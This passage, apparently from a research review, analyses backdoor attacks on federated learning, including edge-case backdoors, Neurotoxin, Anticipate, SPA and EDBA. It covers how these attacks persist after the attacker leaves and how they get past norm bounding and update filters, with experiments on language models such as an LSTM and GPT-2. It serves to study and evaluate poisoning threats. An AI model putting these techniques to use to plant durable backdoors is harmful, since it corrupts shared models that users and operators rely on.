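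The second proposition about detection is specifically about rare inputs. It holds that a backdoor can sit in such a small region of the input space that no method based on gradients is likely to find it. (Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, and a search can follow them toward unusual behavior.)

The proof in Wang and colleagues' preprint uses two very simple networks and inputs whose n entries are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, like a picture in which every pixel has a random brightness. One network always outputs zero. The other outputs zero unless the average brightness exceeds one half. The preprint gives an upper bound of e^(−n/2) on the size of this exceptional region, which is tiny for any realistic picture.

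The true share is one half, because replacing each picture with its negative swaps the bright pictures and the dark ones. Random testing would therefore find the difference between the networks after about two tries. The preprint cites Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average strays from its expected value by a given margin, but the margin here is zero, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

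The repair is easy. If the second network responds only when the average exceeds 1/2 + c, with c between 0 and 1/2, the region has size at most

exp(−2c²n).

For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, so with c = 0.1 the bound is exp(−15.68), or about one random picture in 6.5 million. Outside that region both networks output a constant zero, so their gradients are also zero and can't guide a search. The proposition is therefore true, even though the preprint's proof is wrong. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues describe the region as "vanishingly small" instead of exponentially small.

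Even the corrected result assumes conditions that differ greatly from those in the experiments. It assumes uniformly distributed data, which photographs are not, and both reviewers who objected to the theory questioned this part of it. One asked how strong the assumption is, and the other asked whether the edge cases used in the experiments really have exponentially small probability. The networks in the proof are also flat by design, while trained networks generally aren't, so a gradient-based search might find a slope leading toward the backdoor. A tester who had a few pictures of Southwest planes could find it without using gradients.

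### The five tasks

The experimental case is broader than any earlier one in this dispute, covering pictures, handwriting and text. Wang and colleagues started each simulation from a model that was already trained:

| Task | Data and model | Clients (per round) | Edge cases and the attacker's label | Starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures | CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes as "truck" | 77.68% |
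| Digits | EMNIST, LeNet | 3,383 (30) | Ardis 7s as "1" | 88% |
| Large pictures | ImageNet, VGG-11 | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume as a random, unrelated class | 69.02% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Sentiment140, LSTM | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as "negative" | 75% |
| Next word | Reddit comments, LSTM | 80,000 (100 or 10) | Sentences about Athens with an unflattering last word | 18.86% |

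VGG and LeNet are types of image classifier, and an LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time. For the Reddit task, the preprint's main text gives 100 clients per round, but its appendix gives 10. With 10 clients, a malicious client's share of each round would be ten times as large.

Wang and colleagues report planting backdoors on all five tasks with an attacker controlling 0.5–1% of clients, and getting some of them past norm bounding and added noise. They leave open whether any defense could stop the attacks. One of them, Kartik Sreenivasan, was less cautious on his website, where he wrote of the paper that "we finally conclude the saga".

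The experiments start from nearly converged models, which helps the attacker because model replacement works best near convergence. They show that an attacker can add an edge-case backdoor at this stage, but not that one planted early would survive until the end of training. This limitation matters less in practice because companies keep training models that are already in use.

The edge-case sets are small. The Southwest set started as 245 photographs, 49 of them for testing. Rotating each photograph turned those 49 into 196 test pictures. The test set for Cretan costumes grew from 33 photographs in the same way. The Lanthimos backdoor had 120 test tweets. Sets this small can show a large effect, but they give only a rough idea of how reliably each backdoor works on new inputs of the same kind.

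The Athens backdoor is an even narrower result. The attacker's data repeats five sentences, such as "Athens is not safe", in varying contexts, and the researchers tested the model on that same data. A high score therefore shows only that the model memorized the attacker's sentences, not that it would generate differently worded criticism of Athens. That may be all an attacker wants from a keyboard, since many people type the same short phrases.

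Only the Reddit clients correspond to real people. The researchers divided the pictures and digits among artificial clients in unequal proportions, and assigned the tweets at random. This matters especially for rare inputs, because real clients differ in what they photograph and write about, and a few of them may hold many examples of any given edge case.

### When honest clients hold the same inputs

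If the edge-case argument is right, a backdoor should weaken once honest clients have correctly labeled copies of the target inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this on all five tasks with the black-box attack. A single attacker took part in every tenth round, or every fourth round for ImageNet. The attacker held all the edge examples in one version, while in the others honest clients held 50% or 90% of them, correctly labeled.

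The backdoor weakened on every task as the honest share grew, as the argument predicts. It was still fairly strong at 50%, which surprised one of the reviewers, since half of the labels were then correct. The explanation probably lies in how the examples were spread. The attacker held one half alone, while about 2% of honest clients shared the other half. In the 90% version, about 5% of honest clients shared the correctly labeled examples. For the CIFAR-10 simulation, with 10 of 200 clients in each round, this works out roughly as follows, assuming that the honest holders had equal shares:

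| Over ten rounds | Honest clients hold 50% | Honest clients hold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest holders in the population | 4 | 10 |
| Times the server picks one of them | 2 | 5 |
| Correctly labeled edge examples used, as a share of the whole set | 25% | 45% |
| Mislabeled edge examples used, as a share of the whole set | 50% | 10% |

In the 50% version, then, training used about twice as many false labels as true ones. In the 90% version, true labels outnumbered false ones by more than four to one. The backdoor persisted when false labels were in the majority, which is less remarkable than persisting against an equal number of true labels.

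The word-prediction test may have been tougher on the attacker. According to the preprint, the researchers distributed 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a flattering version of the Athens sentence at random among 80,000 clients. Far more than 2% or 5% of clients would then have held the flattering version, so the preprint and the published paper are hard to reconcile on this point.

The result suggests that a backdoor benefits when honest holders of the input are few compared with the attacker's clients. An input can be rare by everyday standards without meeting that condition. Suppose one in a thousand of 100 million phone users sometimes writes about Lanthimos, which makes 100,000 honest holders. Shejwalkar and colleagues' 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning would allow 10,000 malicious phones. The honest holders would outnumber them ten to one, although each malicious phone could influence the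 model much more on this topic than a user who mentions it once a month.

A benchmark exaggerates rarity for the same reason. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures include no Southwest planes, but millions of people's photo albums do. Those albums may not help, because photographs on a phone usually have no labels. In next-word prediction, however, the word the user types next serves as the label, so every mention of Athens by an honest user counts as training data.

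### Larger models are easier targets

Sun and colleagues asked in 2019 whether models with more spare capacity are easier to backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested this on two of their tasks, again with one black-box attacker every ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, they compared the standard VGG-9 with versions half and twice as wide. On Sentiment140, they varied the size of the LSTM's internal vectors from 25 to 200.

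The backdoor was easier to plant in the wide VGG-9 than in the standard one, and harder in the thin one. In the LSTM, it was easy to plant at sizes of 100 and above, and harder below that. These results fit the idea that a larger model can store the attacker's exceptions without losing what it needs for ordinary inputs. Their direction also matches the theorem, whose condition is easier to meet when layers are wide.

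Shrinking the model is a weak defense, because the smaller versions were also less accurate on their main task. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence covers only two tasks, so we don't know how far the trend continues. Still, the trend weakens the skeptics' case, because companies generally want larger models.

### Natural inputs from outside the task

Wang and colleagues ruled out inputs with p = 0 as too easy to detect. By contrast, *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* says that inputs from a class missing from the honest data are probably the stealthiest targets as far as the data are concerned, because developers don't think to test for them.

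*On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) provides evidence for both positions. In its main experiment, the attack trained a CIFAR-10 classifier of animals and vehicles to give handwritten digits one chosen label. As Wang and colleagues would have expected, malicious updates in a plain version of the attack differed noticeably from honest ones, and defences rejected most of them. Multi-krum, which leaves out updates far from the rest, accepted only 5.5% of the malicious updates, and FLAME, which filters updates mainly by their direction, accepted 4.5%.

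A stealthier version kept each malicious model close to one trained on the same client's clean data. The two filters then accepted more than 60% of malicious updates. With 20% of clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded on at least 99% of test digits under seven of the eight existing defenses, and on 67% under the eighth. With no defense, it succeeded on 99%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 91.8%, compared with 91.9% without an attack.

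A backdoor's success depends on which foreign inputs the attacker picks and how much the clients' data differ. On a traffic-sign classifier, a backdoor on pictures of clothing succeeded 12% of the time against Multi-krum and 25% against FLAME. A backdoor on photographed house numbers, which a car's camera would see, succeeded more than 90% of the time against both. In a simulation with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, both filters held the house-number backdoor to about 10% or less when all clients had similar data, but failed almost completely when the data were uneven.

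Xu and colleagues also propose a defense that uses batch normalization layers, which many image models contain. These layers keep a running record of the average and spread of the values passing through them. Training on foreign pictures distorts this record even when the weights look normal. The defense sorts the clients' models into two groups by the record in the first such layer and discards the smaller group. On CIFAR-10, this cut the backdoor's success rate to about 8%, close to the 6% that remained with a perfect filter that removed every malicious update.

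The check works only if the server can inspect individual models, which secure aggregation prevents, and if the model has batch normalization layers. Wang and colleagues removed these layers from their VGG-9 because they can harm accuracy in federated learning. Xu and colleagues also assume the attacker doesn't know which defense the server uses.

We can infer little from their study about production systems with millions of phones. They didn't test plain norm bounding, and their lowest share of malicious clients, 20%, is 2,000 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' maximum for attackers who control the training on a device. The study is more relevant to small groups of organizations, where four dishonest members out of twenty would be 20% and could take part in every round.

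## The case from persistence: durable backdoors

Honest clients rarely hold the inputs that trigger an edge-case backdoor, so they seldom correct it directly, but their training still changes the weights that those inputs share with other inputs. A working backdoor may therefore disappear within a few dozen rounds. This supports the view that poisoning is a small practical threat, because a compromised phone in a large system is seldom selected for training again, and the company may release the model long after the attacker's last update. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to make backdoors last after the attacker stops sending updates by targeting weights that honest clients rarely change.

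### Why backdoors fade

Zhang and colleagues use a backdoor made of a single weight to explain why backdoors fade. The attacker's model differs from the shared model only in w_i, which the attacker wants to keep at some positive value. Suppose the attacker succeeds in round t and then leaves. If the best model for the honest clients also uses w_i, any later round may push it back down, so the probability that the attacker's change survives falls with each round.

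If each round independently has a 6% chance of erasing the change, the probability that the change survives n rounds is 0.94ⁿ, which drops below one half after 12 rounds. With a 1% chance per round, this takes 69 rounds. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much longer a change can last if the attacker chooses a weight that honest clients disturb less often.

A real backdoor depends on many weights, and honest training shifts them gradually, so backdoor accuracy usually declines slowly even if nobody detects the attack. A server can speed up this decline by retraining the model on devices it trusts. Zhang and colleagues found that a short period of retraining was enough to erase the earlier kinds of backdoor.

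### Measuring how long a backdoor lasts

Zhang and colleagues call the time that a backdoor survives its lifespan. Let t count the rounds after the attacker's last one, and let θ_t be the shared model in round t. D̂ is a set of inputs that should set off the backdoor, α(θ_t, D̂) is the share of them on which the model gives the attacker's output, and κ is a threshold, usually 50%. The lifespan is

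l = max { t : α(θ_t, D̂) > κ }.

This formula picks the last round in which backdoor accuracy exceeds the threshold, but the verbal definition picks the first round in which accuracy falls below it. If accuracy in the rounds after the attack is 80%, 45%, 60% and 30%, the formula gives a lifespan of 3 and the verbal definition gives 2. The difference can be much larger when accuracy fluctuates.

Lifespan also doesn't measure how often a backdoor works above or below the 50% threshold. Over 60 rounds, a backdoor that works 99% of the time has the same lifespan as one that works 51% of the time. A keyboard that completes a phrase with the attacker's insult 40% of the time counts as recovered. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The Neurotoxin version fell below 50% after 67 rounds but was still above zero after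 more than 170.

A model can reach 50% by guessing in a task with two possible answers, so Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold to 75% for their two sentiment tests. Some of their supplementary results for those tests use 60%.

### How Neurotoxin works

A gradient is the list of numbers that determines how training changes each weight. The attack relies on an observation from earlier research that a few entries usually supply most of an honest gradient's length. Suppose a model has ten weights, and honest training changes two of them by 3 and 4 and the other eight by 0.1 each. The update's length is √(9 + 16 + 0.08), or about 5.01, and the two large entries supply 99.7% of the squared length. A backdoor that depends on those two weights will probably not survive the round, but one that depends on the other eight has to withstand changes of only 0.1 each.

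A Neurotoxin attacker trains the backdoor as usual but avoids changing the weights that honest clients change most. The attacker can't see the next honest update, so they predict which weights those will be from the previous round's change to the shared model.

This slows the fading but doesn't stop it, because changes of 0.1 add up to 3 after thirty rounds if they are all in the same direction. The attacker also gives up some of the weights that would be most useful for the backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues barred the attacker from changing a large share of the weights, the backdoor became hard to learn, and in the worst cases it lasted one round, compared with 78 for the ordinary version.

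### The Reddit experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared Neurotoxin with ordinary backdoors on ten tasks. Two involved predicting the next word in Reddit comments, two involved classifying the sentiment of tweets and film reviews, and six involved classifying images. Four of the image tasks used edge-case backdoors. Each simulation had between 1,000 and 8,000 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The server always applied norm bounding, at the tightest limit that didn't interfere with honest training. One malicious client took part in each round of the attack, and none did afterward.

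The main task was next-word prediction with a small LSTM. The attacker wanted the model to finish certain phrases with an insult. The phrases began generalizations about people of some nationality, people of some skin color, or roads in some place. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rounds in which the attacker took part. Each cell of this table gives the lifespan of the ordinary backdoor, followed by that of the Neurotoxin version:

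| Phrases about | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| Skin color | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Roads | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

Neurotoxin backdoors lasted longer than ordinary ones in every case, but their advantage shrank as the attack got longer, from roughly three to six times the ordinary lifespan after 40 rounds to as little as 1.1 times after 100. On two of the three sets of phrases, the backdoor from a 100-round ordinary attack outlasted the one from a 40-round Neurotoxin attack. Neurotoxin is thus partly a substitute for taking part more often, which random selection makes difficult in a large system.

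The phrases about nationality and skin color consist mostly of common words. Honest clients often change the weights that handle these words, and the ordinary backdoor disappeared fastest on these phrases. The phrases about roads include "Roads in Athens", which resembles the edge-case backdoor that Wang and colleagues tested in 2020. The ordinary backdoor lasted longest on the road phrases, although the difference was small after only 40 rounds of attack. Rarity and Neurotoxin protect against the same kind of interference, which would explain why Neurotoxin adds less durability when the input is already rare.

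Zhang and colleagues then shortened the trigger. After 80 rounds of attack, the ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds with a three-word trigger, 54 with two words and 32 with one. With Neurotoxin, the backdoor lasted 123, 93 and 122 rounds respectively. Honest clients thus removed the ordinary one-word backdoor in less than half the time the attacker needed to plant it.

With 100 clients in each round instead of 10, the attacker's share of the average drops from a tenth to a hundredth. After 150 rounds of attack, Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary one. These lifespans are longer than some of those with 10 clients, but the attack was also much longer.

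When the malicious client joined only every other round, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 and the Neurotoxin backdoor's fell from 70 to 51. A malicious phone in a real system would participate far less often, and honest clients could undo most of the attack between its turns.

A company watching overall accuracy would have seen very little change on the Reddit data, where accuracy fell from 16.65% to between 16.3% and 16.6%. The normal figure is low because guessing the exact next word is hard. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where a common-input backdoor lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 62.3% by the end of the attack under Neurotoxin, and to 65.2% under the ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minor and equal for both attacks, which fits the Reddit results better than the CIFAR-10 results.

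### Twice as long or five times as long

Zhang and colleagues say both that Neurotoxin doubles the durability of existing backdoors and that its backdoors last five times as long. The larger figure describes the nationality phrases after 40 rounds of attack, where 67 rounds against 11 is in fact a factor of six. "Double" is closer to what they found across the other tasks:

| Task | Ordinary lifespan | Neurotoxin lifespan |
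|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, common inputs | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-10, edge cases | – | About double |
| CIFAR-100, common inputs | 943 | 1,723 |
| Tweets (60% threshold) | 278 | 416 |
| Film reviews | – | Little gain |
| Reddit with GPT-2 | – | No significant gain |
| Digits and letters, edge cases | – | Marginal gain |

Two edge-case tasks are missing from the table because the backdoor hardly faded. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, each client had almost no data related to the target inputs, so honest training erased the backdoor too slowly to measure a lifespan. On the handwritten-digit task, the Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds.

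In most of the cases with little gain, the ordinary backdoor was already hard to remove. The clearest example is GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters in the version tested. After the attack stopped, the ordinary backdoor remained much stronger in GPT-2 than in the LSTM. Zhang and colleagues infer that large models are harder to clean, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' 2020 finding that larger models are easier to backdoor. But size may not explain the whole difference, because the two models also differ in architecture and the attack began at round 0 for GPT-2 and round 2,000 for the LSTM.

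Zhang and colleagues' results extend the case against the skeptics to common-input backdoors, which had looked weak. Neurotoxin helps most with this kind, which Sun and colleagues tested in 2019, so an attacker may not need to look for rare inputs.

### What the curvature measurements show

To explain the longer lifespans, Zhang and colleagues measured how sensitive each backdoor is to changes in the weights. They used the attacker's loss, which is low when the backdoor works and rises as it fails. If small changes in the weights raise this loss steeply, honest training can break the backdoor quickly.

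The Hessian matrix, H, describes this steepness. It contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal, measures curvature over all directions together, and its largest eigenvalue measures curvature in the steepest direction. If every weight changes by a small random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the expected rise in the loss is about

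½ σ² tr(H).

The measurements agree with the lifespans:

| Data | Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lifespan | 116 | 405 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian trace | 2,331 | 668 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest eigenvalue | 899 | 210 |
| Tweets | Lifespan | 278 | 416 |
| Tweets | Hessian trace | 0.097 | 0.027 |
| Tweets | Largest eigenvalue | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The CIFAR-10 lifespan is longer here than in the previous table because this run used a different Neurotoxin setting. With σ at 0.01, the formula gives an expected rise in the CIFAR-10 loss of about 0.12 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.03 for Neurotoxin. The Neurotoxin backdoor is therefore in a flatter region of the loss surface, where the model's weights can change more before the backdoor stops working.

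The trace is a poor predictor of the lifespan itself. It fell by a factor of about 3.5 on both data sets, but the lifespan rose by a factor of 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 on the tweets. The ordinary backdoor on tweets had a trace about 24,000 times smaller than the one on CIFAR-10, yet it lasted only 2.4 times as long, though the two lifespans were measured at somewhat different thresholds.

The curvature measurements support the explanation that Neurotoxin backdoors tolerate more disturbance, but a company can't use them to predict how long a particular backdoor will last. Honest updates follow the honest clients' data rather than random directions, so a backdoor in a fairly flat region can still disappear quickly if those updates keep pushing in one of its few steep directions. The measurements also describe the model just after the attack, and after several hundred rounds it may be in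 a region with different curvature.

### Planning for the other clients

Neurotoxin's forecast depends on knowing what changed in the previous round. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, point out that a randomly selected client is unlikely to have that information. Their attack, Anticipate, uses the attacker's own data to simulate honest clients' next few rounds of updates. The attacker then looks for an update that keeps the backdoor working after those simulated rounds, instead of one that works best immediately.

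Wen and colleagues tested this with one malicious client among the ten in a round. In their more realistic version, the attacker joined in 50 or 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, and honest training continued until round 2,000. The server used norm bounding. They report average backdoor accuracy instead of lifespan. After the last attack, the averages over five runs were:

| Task | Ordinary attack | Anticipate |
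|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clients with different data | 48% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, clients with similar data | 59% | 81% |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 11% | 31% |
| Tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos (edge case) | 27% | 30% |

In the CIFAR-10 run that Wen and colleagues plotted, backdoor accuracy at the end of training was still about 60% with Anticipate, compared with about 20% with the ordinary attack. Anticipate helped much less when the attacker joined consecutive rounds, presumably because a returning attacker can repair the backdoor before honest clients' updates weaken it much. In that setting, when CIFAR-10 clients held different data, backdoor accuracy averaged 68% with Anticipate and 64% with the ordinary attack.

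The text results are weaker. Anticipate nearly tripled the average on Reddit, but only to 31%. On the Lanthimos tweets, one of the edge cases from "Attack of the Tails", neither attack kept the average above 30%. So rare inputs don't guarantee persistence, at least when the attack comes early in training.

Anticipate also planted backdoors faster than Neurotoxin and did better overall. But Wen and colleagues had to change Neurotoxin for this comparison so that it estimated the important weights from the attacker's data instead of from the previous round. This is a fair test of an attacker the server picks at random, but it may underestimate Neurotoxin when the attacker takes part continuously.

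The number of honest clients in a round limits Anticipate too. It worked well with fewer than 20 clients per round, but above that the attacker needed more than 100 attack rounds. Large cross-device systems use more than 20 clients per round, so these test conditions favor the attacker.

### Changing the trigger or the model's internal representation

Other researchers have tried to reduce the conflict between the backdoor and honest training by changing what the model learns. Chameleon, an attack that Dai and Li published in 2023, changes the model's internal representation of pictures. According to *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), it exploits relationships between examples through contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of similar pictures together and pushes others apart. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) changes the trigger instead. Its full-combination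 attack splits an artificial trigger into pieces and trains the model on many combinations of them, so that the model learns the pattern more completely. The paper reports that, 120 rounds after the attack, the success rate on traffic signs was more than 50% above the baseline's.

Zhu and colleagues propose their own attack, SPA. An ordinary backdoor teaches the model to connect a trigger with a label, which gives the trigger a separate place in the model's internal representation. SPA instead makes the model represent a picture with the trigger much as it represents ordinary pictures in the target class. Honest clients keep training the model to recognize that class, so their updates are less likely to undo the change.

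The persistence test used three malicious clients among 100. The server picked ten clients at random in each round and used no defense. The attackers could act only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, which gave them an average of 30 malicious updates. After the attack, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, while most of the other attacks faded quickly.

SPA's trigger probably explains part of its persistence. The attacker adjusts a noise pattern until the current model already tends to classify images containing it as the target class. The trigger is therefore similar to an adversarial example, and honest training may fail to remove the weakness because the attacker didn't have to create all of it. A3FL, the only other attack with comparable persistence, also optimizes its trigger, which fits this explanation. Testing the same noise on an unpoisoned model would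 show how much of SPA's success comes from the backdoor.

An attacker also has to add SPA's noise to every picture they want the model to misread, so an innocent user can't trigger the backdoor by photographing an unusual plane or typing a phrase. SPA's persistence for nine hundred rounds is therefore weak evidence of how long an edge-case backdoor would survive.

The same applies to the image experiments in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their attack, EDBA, repeatedly adjusts the trigger to maximize the difference between the model's outputs with and without it. This is meant to keep the backdoor separate enough from the main task that honest training on the main task leaves the backdoor intact. EDBA and SPA both optimize the trigger against the current model, but SPA follows almost the opposite principle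 by blending the backdoor into an ordinary class, so the two explanations of durability are hard to reconcile.

In EDBA's durability test on CIFAR-10, attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left. Backdoor accuracy remained high for more than 1,000 further rounds, even though the server used the FLAME defense. Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually declined in the same test. The paper doesn't give the share of malicious clients for this test, but the share was 25% in its tests of defenses on the same data. With that many attackers, a backdoor could be very deeply embedded by round 400.

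### A natural trigger and a long remainder

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that doesn't require altering the input. Four simulated agencies trained a system to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One compromised agency taught the model to treat anomalous events in low light as normal. It changed only rarely updated weights, as in Neurotoxin. The attack began in round 50 and lasted about 30 rounds, and honest training then continued until round 1,000.

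Under ordinary averaging, when the compromised agency attacked in every round, the model missed an average of 77% of low-light anomalies at its worst. An intermittent attack reached 57%. In all settings, however, the miss rate was above 50% in only one to ten rounds after the attack, so these backdoors were very short-lived by the usual definition.

At a lower threshold, they appear much more persistent. Kaur and colleagues report that under ordinary averaging, the intermittent attack kept the miss rate above 25% for an average of 336 rounds, not necessarily consecutive. By another of their measures, the miss rate settled below 25% after an average of 120 rounds. Both figures can be right only if the second measure smooths over short-term variation, since a miss rate that stayed below 25% after round 120 couldn't have exceeded it in 336 rounds. The miss rate seems to have hovered around 25%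 for much of the remaining training, moving up and down by about six points.

Some of those misses would probably have happened without an attack, because dark video is hard to classify. Showing that the lasting misses come from a backdoor would require subtracting a clean model's miss rate on the same low-light videos, which the paper's text doesn't report. The test is also small, since only the low-light videos among the test set's 190 anomalous ones count toward the result.

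The continuous attack gives another reason for caution. It peaked much higher than the intermittent attack but was above 25% in slightly fewer rounds, about 301 on average compared with 336. If most of the remainder came from the backdoor, such different attacks would probably have produced more different totals. The similar totals would fit both models having largely returned to their normal error rate.

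Kaur and colleagues' study is still relevant to cross-silo learning, where persistence matters less because the compromised agency could resume the attack in any later round.

### Why these lifespans can't be ranked

The main results differ in almost every condition that affects fading:

| Attack and data | Attack window | Malicious clients per round | Defense | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
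| Neurotoxin, Reddit | 40 rounds | 1 of 10 | Norm bounding | Above 50% for 67 rounds |
| Neurotoxin, Reddit | 150 rounds | 1 of 100 | Norm bounding | Above 50% for 154 rounds |
| Anticipate, CIFAR-10 | 100 random rounds out of 500 | 1 of 10 when present | Norm bounding | About 60% at round 2,000 |
| SPA, images | 100 rounds | 0.3 of 10 on average | None | Above 90% for over 900 rounds |
| EDBA, CIFAR-10 | 400 rounds | Not reported | FLAME | High for over 1,000 rounds |
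| STAIN-FL, video | About 30 rounds | 0 or 1 of 4 | None | Above 50% in 1–10 rounds |

The largest durability figures come from image classifiers with optimized triggers, and the smallest from natural inputs. The task can also affect durability more than the attack does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary backdoor on common inputs lasted 943 rounds on CIFAR-100, fourteen times as long as the 67 rounds a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted on Reddit.

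Results for the same attack vary just as much between papers. Zhu and colleagues tested Chameleon on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client among 100 and no defense, and its success rate was 49%. In the EDBA paper's comparison, also on CIFAR-10 with no defense, Chameleon's success rate was 97%. Neurotoxin's was 64% in the first paper and 95% in the second. The EDBA paper's defense tests used 25% malicious clients, which probably explains most of the gap.

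Zhu and colleagues' success rates of 49% and 64% also don't measure durability, although both attacks were designed for it. The team recorded them at round 2,100, just as the attack window closed. An ordinary backdoor scored 67% in the same test, so neither durable attack had an advantage in planting the backdoor. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that Neurotoxin is slow to take effect when the attacker has few turns, so its durability is little use to an attacker who doesn't get enough turns to plant the backdoor.

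### Learning rate and closeness to convergence

The speed of fading also depends on how honest clients train, which the attacker doesn't control. In the one-weight example, let w* be the value that honest training prefers, and suppose the attacker has moved the weight to w₀. If each round amounts to one small training step, the distance left after n rounds is

w_n − w* = (1 − ηh)ⁿ (w₀ − w*).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and h is the curvature of the honest clients' loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the model moves away from w*. If ηh is 0.06, honest training removes half of the attacker's change in about 12 rounds. With a learning rate one-tenth as high, removing half of the same change takes about 116 rounds, roughly ten times as long.

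Companies often lower the learning rate late in training to help the model converge. A backdoor planted then would fade more slowly than one planted earlier. Raising the rate again, for instance to adapt the model to new data, would make the backdoor fade faster. Comparisons of how long backdoors last are therefore fair only if the honest clients train the same way in each experiment.

The formula also suggests a weakness in Neurotoxin. An honest gradient can be small because the weight has little effect on the clients' loss (h is small) or because the weight is already close to w*. In the second case, honest updates will pull the weight back strongly once the attacker moves it. The two cases are harder to tell apart near convergence, when most weights are close to w*. Neurotoxin can still work under these conditions, as it did on Reddit, where the model had stopped improving.

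Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2018 that backdoors planted early in training tend to fade fastest, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that planting one late isn't enough to make it last. The Reddit model's accuracy was almost constant throughout, yet the ordinary backdoor on nationality phrases lasted only 11 rounds. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary backdoor lasted 943 rounds even though accuracy was still rising, from 40% when the attack began to 53% when the backdoor faded. Zhang and colleagues attribute this slow fading to how little relevant data each honest client had. How often honest training updates the backdoor's weights apparently matters at least as much as how close the model is to convergence.

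How long a backdoor must last depends on when the company releases the model. Suppose the company trains for 5,000 rounds and releases only the final version, and the attacker's last turn comes at a random point. A backdoor with a lifespan of 67 rounds then has a 1.3% chance of still exceeding 50% accuracy at release, and one with a lifespan of 1,000 rounds has a 20% chance. But if the company keeps training and releases a new version every 100 rounds, even the 67-round backdoor has a 67% chance of being in a released version. Users would then keep the backdoored version until the next release, although honest clients might have repaired the server's copy long before.

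## Whether these backdoors get past norm bounding

Norm bounding limits the length of each client's update in each round, but not its direction or the number of rounds in which the client takes part. So an attacker can still build up a backdoor in small steps, and the two sides disagree about whether training by honest clients undoes those steps faster than the attacker can add them.

### How far an attacker can move the model

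Suppose n clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and k of them are malicious. If the server clips every update to length τ, the malicious clients together can move the shared model by at most

s = kτ / n.

With a limit of 2 and one attacker among ten clients, s is 0.2, so the attacker can move the model a distance of at most 0.2 per round. A backdoor that requires moving the model a distance of 1 takes at least five attacked rounds. The attacker achieves this minimum only if every malicious update has the maximum length, all of them point the same way, and honest clients undo none of the movement. Halving the limit raises the minimum to ten rounds.

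In practice, honest clients undo some of the movement. Suppose they remove a fixed fraction f of it in each round, and the attacker takes part in every g-th round. Each attack adds s, and a share (1 − f)^g of the earlier movement is left when the next attack comes. Adding up these remainders gives a ceiling on how far the model can be from its honest position just after an attack:

s / (1 − (1 − f)^g).

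For s = 0.2, the ceilings are:

| Undone by honest clients per round | Attack every round | Every 10 rounds | Every 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 6% | 3.3 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 20 | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 20 | 2.1 |

Wherever the ceiling is below 1, the attacker never reaches a backdoor at distance 1, however long training continues. If honest clients undo 1% of the progress per round, an attacker who takes part in every tenth round reaches it on the seventh attack. The percentages are invented, and real training doesn't pull the model back at a constant rate. But the table shows how the same norm bound can stop one backdoor and only delay another.

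### Why a rare input may need less movement

Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that a backdoor can need less change in the weights when the network represents its target inputs differently from ordinary ones, so a 7 in an unfamiliar style may be an easier target than an everyday one. Honest clients also have few examples of the unfamiliar style, which should keep f low. But the theorem covers only one way of building a backdoor, and recording only whether a backdoor succeeds doesn't show whether the cause was a small change in the weights or slow repair.

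Norm bounding still stops the original model replacement attack when the backdoor uses rare inputs, because enlarging an update can raise its norm only as far as the limit. With ten clients and a limit of 2, the attacker's update moves the model by at most 0.2, however much the attacker enlarges it.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *RoFL* on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Without a norm limit, one malicious client planted a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update 30-fold on the digits and 100-fold on the photographs. A limit of 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs stopped this attack on common inputs, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. Single-round attacks on rare inputs also failed under a limit, so an attacker needs more than one round to get past norm bounding.

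### The test with one attack every ten rounds

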